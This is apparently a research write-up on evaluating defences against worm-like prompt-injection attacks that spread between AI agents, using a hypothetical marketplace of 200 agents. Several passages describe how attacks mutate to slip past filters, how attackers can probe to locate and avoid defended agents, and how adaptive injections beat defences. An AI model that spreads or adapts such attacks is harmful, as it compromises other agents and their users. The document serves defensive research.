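Kannan, Subramanian and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing Cooperative Containment of Fast Scanning Worms*, studied how smaller networks could defend themselves against worms. In their model, a firewall checks the traffic leaving its network for signs of infection. If it finds any, it marks the suspicious traffic or sends a warning, and other firewalls in the scheme start filtering. Each firewall can report only an infection in its own network, so a malicious member cannot accuse an innocent one. Malicious members can still pretend to be infected, so the others wait for warnings from several firewalls before they act.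 Waiting for more warnings makes it harder for malicious members to trigger filtering but lets the worm infect more networks.

With 10% of 100,000 networks taking part, 95% of the participants escaped a worm as aggressive as the worst then known. The scheme could also tolerate between 100 and 1,000 malicious firewalls. However, it did not protect the other networks, where infected machines could go on infecting one another. Kannan and colleagues saw no way to prevent this without help from the internet's core routers, so the worm would still infect about nine in ten of all networks. Companies that share warnings about attacks on their agents, as they might under federated governance, could probably protect themselves in a similar way without protecting anybody else.

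### Messages that change as they travel

Content filtering did well in these simulations because every copy of the worm was the same. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its form with every infection, content filtering would work no better than blacklisting. Against a worm like Code Red, defenders would then have 20 minutes to react to each new infection instead of two hours to react to the first.

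Malicious messages between AI agents can change in this way without any effort by the attacker, because models often rewrite what they pass on. A filter that looks for exact wording may catch the first message and miss the next. The rewriting can also weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues followed AgentWorm through 90 chains of up to five infections each. Chains averaged 4.8 infections through add-ons and 4.1 through web pages, both of which carry the same content every time. The average was 3.0 through direct messages, where an order that claimed to come from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a fellow agent.

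For now, an attacker who wants to spread far has a reason to use a fixed link or add-on, which a platform or registry can recognise and block. This may change as models get better at copying text exactly or at persuading one another in their own words. A filter that uses a model to judge each message's meaning might still catch reworded attacks, but it would have to distinguish them from the many ordinary messages that ask an agent to do something.

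Agents' messages are also harder to inspect from the network. During the Code Red outbreak, some routers could search web traffic for text that identified the worm. Most traffic is now encrypted, so the messaging platform or the model provider is usually best placed to read an agent's messages, and each sees only part of the attack's path. If Telegram blocks a malicious message, for instance, the same content may still spread through documents shared outside Telegram.

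## How to justify and vary the assumption

An analyst who assumes that the defender controls only a few agents should say whose position this describes and test how much the results depend on it. Suppose 200 agents in an online marketplace send one another pictures of products, and an attack like the one in Agent Smith starts to spread in those pictures. A firm that runs 5 of the agents can change those 5. The marketplace operator owns no agents but carries every message. A supplier whose software runs 120 of the agents could update all 120. The assumption is true of the firm but not of the supplier.

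The analysis can follow seven steps:

1. Name the defender and the deployment.
2. Fill in the access profile.
3. Give evidence for each entry.
4. Vary one entry at a time, then the pairs that are likely to interact.
5. Compare defences at equal access.
6. Report the currently infected share, the ever-infected share and the time to recovery.
7. State where the conclusion changes.

### Whether assuming little access is cautious

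An analyst might hope to skip most of these steps by assuming very little access. If the firm can contain the attack with 5 agents, a defender with those 5 and 15 more can also contain it, because it can leave the other 15 alone. Adding agents therefore cannot make the best attainable result worse.

This argument is sound for the best attainable result, but a study usually reports how one particular defence performed, and the ranking of defences can reverse as access grows. A cure would probably do better than FLP on the firm's 5 agents, but FLP would probably do better if all 200 agents could run it. An analyst who studied only the first case might recommend the cure to someone who could run FLP on every agent. The published comparison has the opposite problem, because Ma and colleagues ran FLP on every agent and Cowpox apparently on only four.

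Assuming little access can also hide simpler remedies, such as deleting the image from every album when one company owns all the agents.

Whether the assumption is cautious also depends on the claim. Limited access makes it harder to show that a defence works, because the defence has to succeed under difficult conditions, but easier to argue that an attack is unstoppable, because it rules out most of the ways to stop the attack.

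The assumption can even be too generous to the defender. In the main tests by Wu and colleagues, the defender controls few agents but knows the encoder that all the others use. Suppose the marketplace's agents use four different encoders in equal numbers. Five agents chosen at random would have about three different encoders among them, on average. But a firm probably runs the same software on all its agents, so it would have only one of the encoders, and its cure might work on only about 50 of the 200 agents. The variety would also hinder the attacker, who could still design an image for several encoders if given time to prepare.

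The caution argument therefore works only when one access profile includes everything in the other. It doesn't apply, for example, when comparing control of 5 agents and knowledge of every agent's encoder with control of 200 agents and knowledge of no encoders, because each profile includes access that the other lacks.

### Evidence for each entry

The table fills in the access profile for the firm and suggests how an analyst could check each entry.

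| Entry | The firm's position | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 of 200 | The operator's register of agents |
| Who chooses them | Fixed by ownership | The firm's own records |
| Rights on each | Can read and edit albums and run the model | A trial of each right on a spare agent |
| Sight of messages | Its own agents' messages | The operator's access rules |
| Contact network | Its own agents' partners | Message logs, and a harmless marker that the firm tries to trace |
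| Other agents' components | Its own encoder only | Suppliers' documentation, or a survey of members |
| Influence on other agents | They save the pictures it sends | A test with partners who agree to take part |
| Time of entry | After the attack reaches one of the 5 | A timed drill |

Trials are better evidence than contracts, because a contractual right may take days to use. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations with agents in a shared environment test them together in a sandbox that resembles the real system. In the marketplace, such a test would let the firm check its influence and response time without sending test images to strangers' agents.

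Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found that only 18 gave an exact number of agents. In 42 of the 44, no agent could join or leave during a test. Yang and colleagues consider a claim about the tolerable share of malicious agents incomplete unless it specifies who can join and who counts as a member. A real marketplace admits new members, and an attacker who registered 200 agents would halve the firm's share from 2.5% to 1.25%.

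An access profile does not record what each defence has to trust or what it can repair if it fails. The firm, for instance, has to trust the operator to deliver its agents' messages unaltered.

### Varying one entry at a time

If the attack is equally likely to reach the agents in any order, it infects an average of about 33 others before it reaches one of the firm's 5 defended agents. With 1 defended agent, the average rises to about 100, and with 20 it falls to about 9. The number also varies a lot by chance. With 5 defended agents, one outbreak in ten would infect more than about 72 others first, so an analyst should report the range as well as the average.

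A delay in making a cure can matter as much as the number of defended agents. Suppose the firm took five rounds to make a cure after first receiving the malicious image. At Agent Smith's default infection rate, and if agents did not forget the image, the infected share would grow from 16% to about 59% in that time. With one defended agent and no delay, the share would be about 50% when the cure appeared.

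*RAPTEE* (Pigaglio, Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues, 2022), an older study of distributed systems, shows how to vary the number of protected machines. It covers networks in which each computer keeps a list of others to contact, and malicious computers try to fill these lists with one another's addresses. In the most resistant earlier system, malicious computers made up 18% of the network but 81% of the entries in honest computers' lists. RAPTEE adds trusted computers, whose hardware can prove they are running the correct program. These computers recognise one another secretly, share addresses, and discard some of the addresses they receive from other computers.

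The experiments used 10,000 nodes, with 1% to 50% of them trusted and 10% to 30% malicious. When 10% of nodes were malicious, making 1% of nodes trusted reduced the malicious entries in honest nodes' lists by about 17%. Raising the trusted share to up to 50% increased the reduction to only about 25%.

Most of the benefit in RAPTEE came from the first few trusted nodes. In the spread equation, by contrast, each extra shielded agent helps a little until coverage reaches 75% and the outbreak ends. Testing a defence at a single level of coverage can't show which pattern it follows.

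### Varying pairs

Yang and colleagues advise researchers to change one feature of a system at a time where possible and to report any others that change with it. Changing features separately makes causes easier to identify, but it can miss interactions, because some features matter only in combination.

In RAPTEE's tests, the best share of addresses for trusted nodes to discard depended on how many nodes were malicious. When 10% were malicious, the best fixed setting was for trusted nodes to discard every address that untrusted nodes sent in reply to their requests. This reduced malicious entries by 11–21%, depending on the number of trusted nodes. When 30% were malicious, the same policy reduced them by at most 5%, because trusted nodes took too long to find one another. Discarding 60% of the addresses reduced malicious entries by 7–15% whatever the malicious share, so it worked better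 than discarding all of them when 30% of nodes were malicious.

An experiment with human players suggests that the effect of the number of trusted members can also depend on what those members can do. Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*, recruited 556 people for 1,080 online games. In each game, 20 players had 60 seconds to agree on red or green, and each could see only the choices of their neighbours in a network. Up to five hidden adversaries earned a bonus if the group failed. The researchers marked up to five of the 20 players as trustworthy, which those players' neighbours could see, and let players send messages in some games.

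Overall, marking players as trustworthy barely affected how often groups agreed. It helped noticeably only when there were five adversaries and players could communicate, in which case groups with at least two marked players did better than groups with none. This is modest evidence, since it is one positive result among several combinations, but it makes sense. Trusted players can do little to help if they can only display a colour, but messages let them give neighbours information they have reason to believe. In the marketplace, an analyst should vary both the number of defended agents and their ability to send warnings that other agents recognise as genuine, and test the two together.

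An earlier study using a simplified model of behaviour found that trusted members helped considerably. The contrast is a reason to check such models against real participants, whether people or AI agents.

### Which placements to test

The firm's results also depend on where its agents are in the marketplace. An analyst should test at least four placements: random, best for the defender, fixed by ownership, and known to the attacker. The table shows how many undefended agents the attack would infect, on average, before reaching a defended one.

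| Placement | 1 defended agent | 5 defended agents | 20 defended agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the defender: attack reaches them 10 times as often as others | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Random: equally often | 100 | 33 | 9 |
| Fixed by ownership: half as often, for a firm with little trade | 133 | 56 | 16 |
| Known to the attacker: a tenth as often | 181 | 130 | 60 |
| Known and avoided completely | 199 | 195 | 180 |

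Hiding which agents are defended can help more than defending more of them. An attacker that recognises 20 defended agents and mostly avoids them infects about 60 others before reaching one, compared with 33 when only 5 agents are defended but the attacker cannot recognise them.

Random placement is a useful baseline because it shows whether choosing agents deliberately works better than chance. *MESA* (2026) tested a method for choosing which message channels to protect when a defender can protect only some of them. In software-engineering tasks with budgets of 10% and 20%, the method did only 1.2 percentage points better than random choice, and an ideal "oracle" choice did far better than both. The agents in these tasks all received the same instructions and could check messages against them. *MESA* limits its strongest claims to systems whose agents have different roles and information.

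The best placement shows the most a defender could gain, but the attacker may respond to it. Hajaj and colleagues simulated this by placing the trusted players first and then the adversaries. They chose good positions by counting how many different neighbours the players could reach. Well-placed trusted players clearly helped against randomly placed adversaries. When the adversaries also took good positions, groups seldom agreed, even with two adversaries.

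In these simulations, five well-placed trusted players sometimes did worse than two, probably because they disagreed and each influenced many neighbours. This is consistent with the caution argument, since the researchers could have marked only two of the five, but it shows that extra access can harm a defender who uses it badly.

The realistic placement for the firm is the one fixed by ownership. An analyst can measure how much content the 5 agents receive compared with other agents. If the firm cannot see enough traffic for this, the analyst can ask the operator. The other placements show how much the firm would gain or lose if that measurement were wrong.

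### When the attacker compromises a defended agent

Defended agents can be attacked too. If one of the firm's 5 defended agents silently stops working, the attack infects an average of about 39 other agents before it reaches a working defended one, compared with 33 when all 5 work. This small increase understates the risk because the 5 agents probably run the same software, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in all of them. An analyst should therefore test the loss of all 5 as well as the loss of one.

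An attacker who takes over a defended agent may also gain information or influence. With Cowpox, the attacker could study the cure before the firm released it and prepare a stronger malicious image. If other agents had learned to act on the firm's warnings, the attacker could send them false ones.

Pigaglio and colleagues tested a limited kind of compromise, in which attackers bought trusted hardware and filled its list with malicious addresses before joining the network. These added nodes did little harm, and sometimes helped, when 1% of nodes were honest trusted ones and few nodes were malicious, because the hardware still forced them to run the correct program. They made the defence noticeably less effective when 30% of nodes were honest trusted ones.

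These tests assume that nobody can break the hardware. The trusted nodes share one secret key, so an attacker who extracted it from a single node could presumably recognise all the others.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defended agent's position may not stay secret for long. An attacker could register in the marketplace, send each agent a weak version of the malicious image, and see which ones later send out a cure. The attacker could then avoid those agents in the next outbreak.

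RAPTEE's tests included attackers who looked for trusted nodes by checking whose lists contained unusually few malicious addresses. When trusted nodes made up 1% of the network and adjusted the share of addresses they discarded, attackers found fewer than 10% of them, and over 98% of the nodes they identified were ordinary. Trusted nodes were easier to find when there were more of them. When they made up 20% of the network and always discarded 60% of addresses, attackers found about 30% of them, and half of the nodes they identified were trusted. Adding defended agents can therefore make each one easier to recognise, and an analyst who varies only their number would miss this effect.

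Attackers can also change the malicious content, and research on prompt injection against single agents shows that this can make attacks more successful. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that kept revising their text after seeing how the defended agent responded. On one small model, the strongest attack succeeded 22% of the time with fixed text and 42% with revisions, averaged over the defences tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) also found that many defences are much less effective against attacks that adapt to them.

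According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), defences that merely report near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Defences that restrict what an agent can do, rather than relying on its model to recognise malicious text, might hold up better. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a standard, independent way to test them against attackers who know the defence.

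None of these four studies shows how much adaptation would help an attack that spreads between agents. A malicious image has to succeed at every hop, so it may be harder to revise than a single injection. Wu and colleagues tested Cowpox against only one adaptive attack, a revised image released once. For the marketplace, an analyst could give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, a fixed number of attempts, and several chances to release a new image after each cure.

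### Reporting the results

An analyst should give every defence the same access profile and report at least three outcomes. The table gives estimates of these outcomes for a cure that the firm releases as soon as the attack reaches one of its agents. The estimates use Agent Smith's default infection rate and assume that the cure spreads as easily as the attack, that cured agents do not relapse, and that agents do not forget the attack image or the cure image.

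| Defended agents | Peak currently infected share | Ever-infected share | Rounds until fewer than 10% are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 97% | 32 |
| 5 | 73% | 91% | 28 |
| 20 | 52% | 74% | 24 |

The same calculation for 4 of 128 agents gives 89% of agents infected at some point, within the 84–92% that Wu and colleagues observed by round 32. But it predicts recovery by about round 26, and their simulations took at least 35 rounds, so the times in the table are probably too short.

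Defender access affects some outcomes more than others. Going from 1 defended agent to 20 lowers the peak share of infected agents by 35 percentage points but shortens recovery by only 8 rounds. Reporting only recovery time would therefore make the number of defended agents look unimportant. The ever-infected share shows that most agents are infected at some point even with 20 defended.

Terms need exact definitions. Thirteen of the works that Yang and colleagues reviewed calculate an "attack success rate", but they count different events, so 60% in one may not mean the same as 60% in another. "Recovery" is just as ambiguous, because a cured agent in Cowpox keeps the malicious image until newer pictures replace it, and the attack could return after every agent has stopped misbehaving. A stricter measure would count the system as recovered only when no album, file or backup contained the image.

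Evaluations should also report usefulness alongside security. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection on tasks that required agents to change their plans and follow some legitimate outside instructions. Without a defence, agents using GPT-4o completed 56% of tasks under attack, and 38% of attacks succeeded. A filter called PIGuard cut successful attacks to 2%, but agents completed only 1% of tasks. With CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance, no attacks succeeded, but agents completed no tasks. AgentDyn's tasks are especially hard for such a defence, and Li and colleagues note that CaMeL remains useful on an older test with more predictable tasks.

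Finally, an analyst should state where the conclusion changes. For the marketplace, the answer depends on the goal:

- To detect the attack before it has infected more than 10% of undefended agents, on average, the firm needs 9 defended agents under random placement, or 18 if the attack reaches them half as often as others.
- To keep the ever-infected share below half with a cure, it needs about 57. The true number may be lower, because the estimate counts only the first defended agent as a source of the cure.
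- To end the outbreak by shielding alone, it needs 150.

A firm with 5 agents falls short of all three goals, so small errors in its access profile would not change these conclusions. The supplier with 120 agents would meet the first two goals if it had the firm's knowledge and rights. Shielding all 120 would not end the outbreak, but it would cut the number of agents carrying the image from about 150 to about 30.

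### Help from the marketplace operator

The operator could help the firm without giving it control of more agents, for example by passing on reports from other members. If the owners of 20 other agents would notice an infection and report it immediately, the firm would have 25 agents that could alert it instead of 5. The attack would then infect an average of about 7 of the remaining agents before the first alert, compared with 33 without the reports. The firm could also get a sample of the malicious image even if the attacker avoided the firm's agents.

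The operator could do more by inspecting messages itself. The firm's 5 agents receive about 2.5% of the marketplace's messages, so inspecting a random 2.5% would detect an attack about as early as those agents do. Inspecting 10% would, on average, catch it after at most about 10 agents were infected. Inspecting every message would catch it on the first attempt to spread.

These figures assume a perfect detector. With a false-alarm rate like that of Wu and colleagues' inspector, checking all 100 messages in each round would produce about three false alarms per round, while checking 10% would produce about one every four rounds. The operator might normally check a sample of messages, then check all of them after an alarm.

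Once the operator had identified the malicious image, it could block every copy sent through the marketplace. If it inspected 10% of messages and blocked the image promptly, and the agents exchanged pictures nowhere else, about 10 agents would ever be infected, compared with about 181 when the firm releases a cure from its 5 agents. The operator's cooperation therefore matters more than any realistic increase in the number of agents the firm owns, and the analyst should report results with and without that cooperation.

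The analyst needs evidence for assuming cooperation, as for any other entry. Reid and colleagues suggest several rules for shared environments that would suit this case, although they propose them for other problems. Members could be required to share monitoring data with the operator to detect price collusion, and they could agree in advance on a joint response plan for data leaks. For limits on shared resources, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the triggers secret so that agents cannot game them. If the marketplace has no such rules, the analyst should not assume that the operator will act within the first few rounds.
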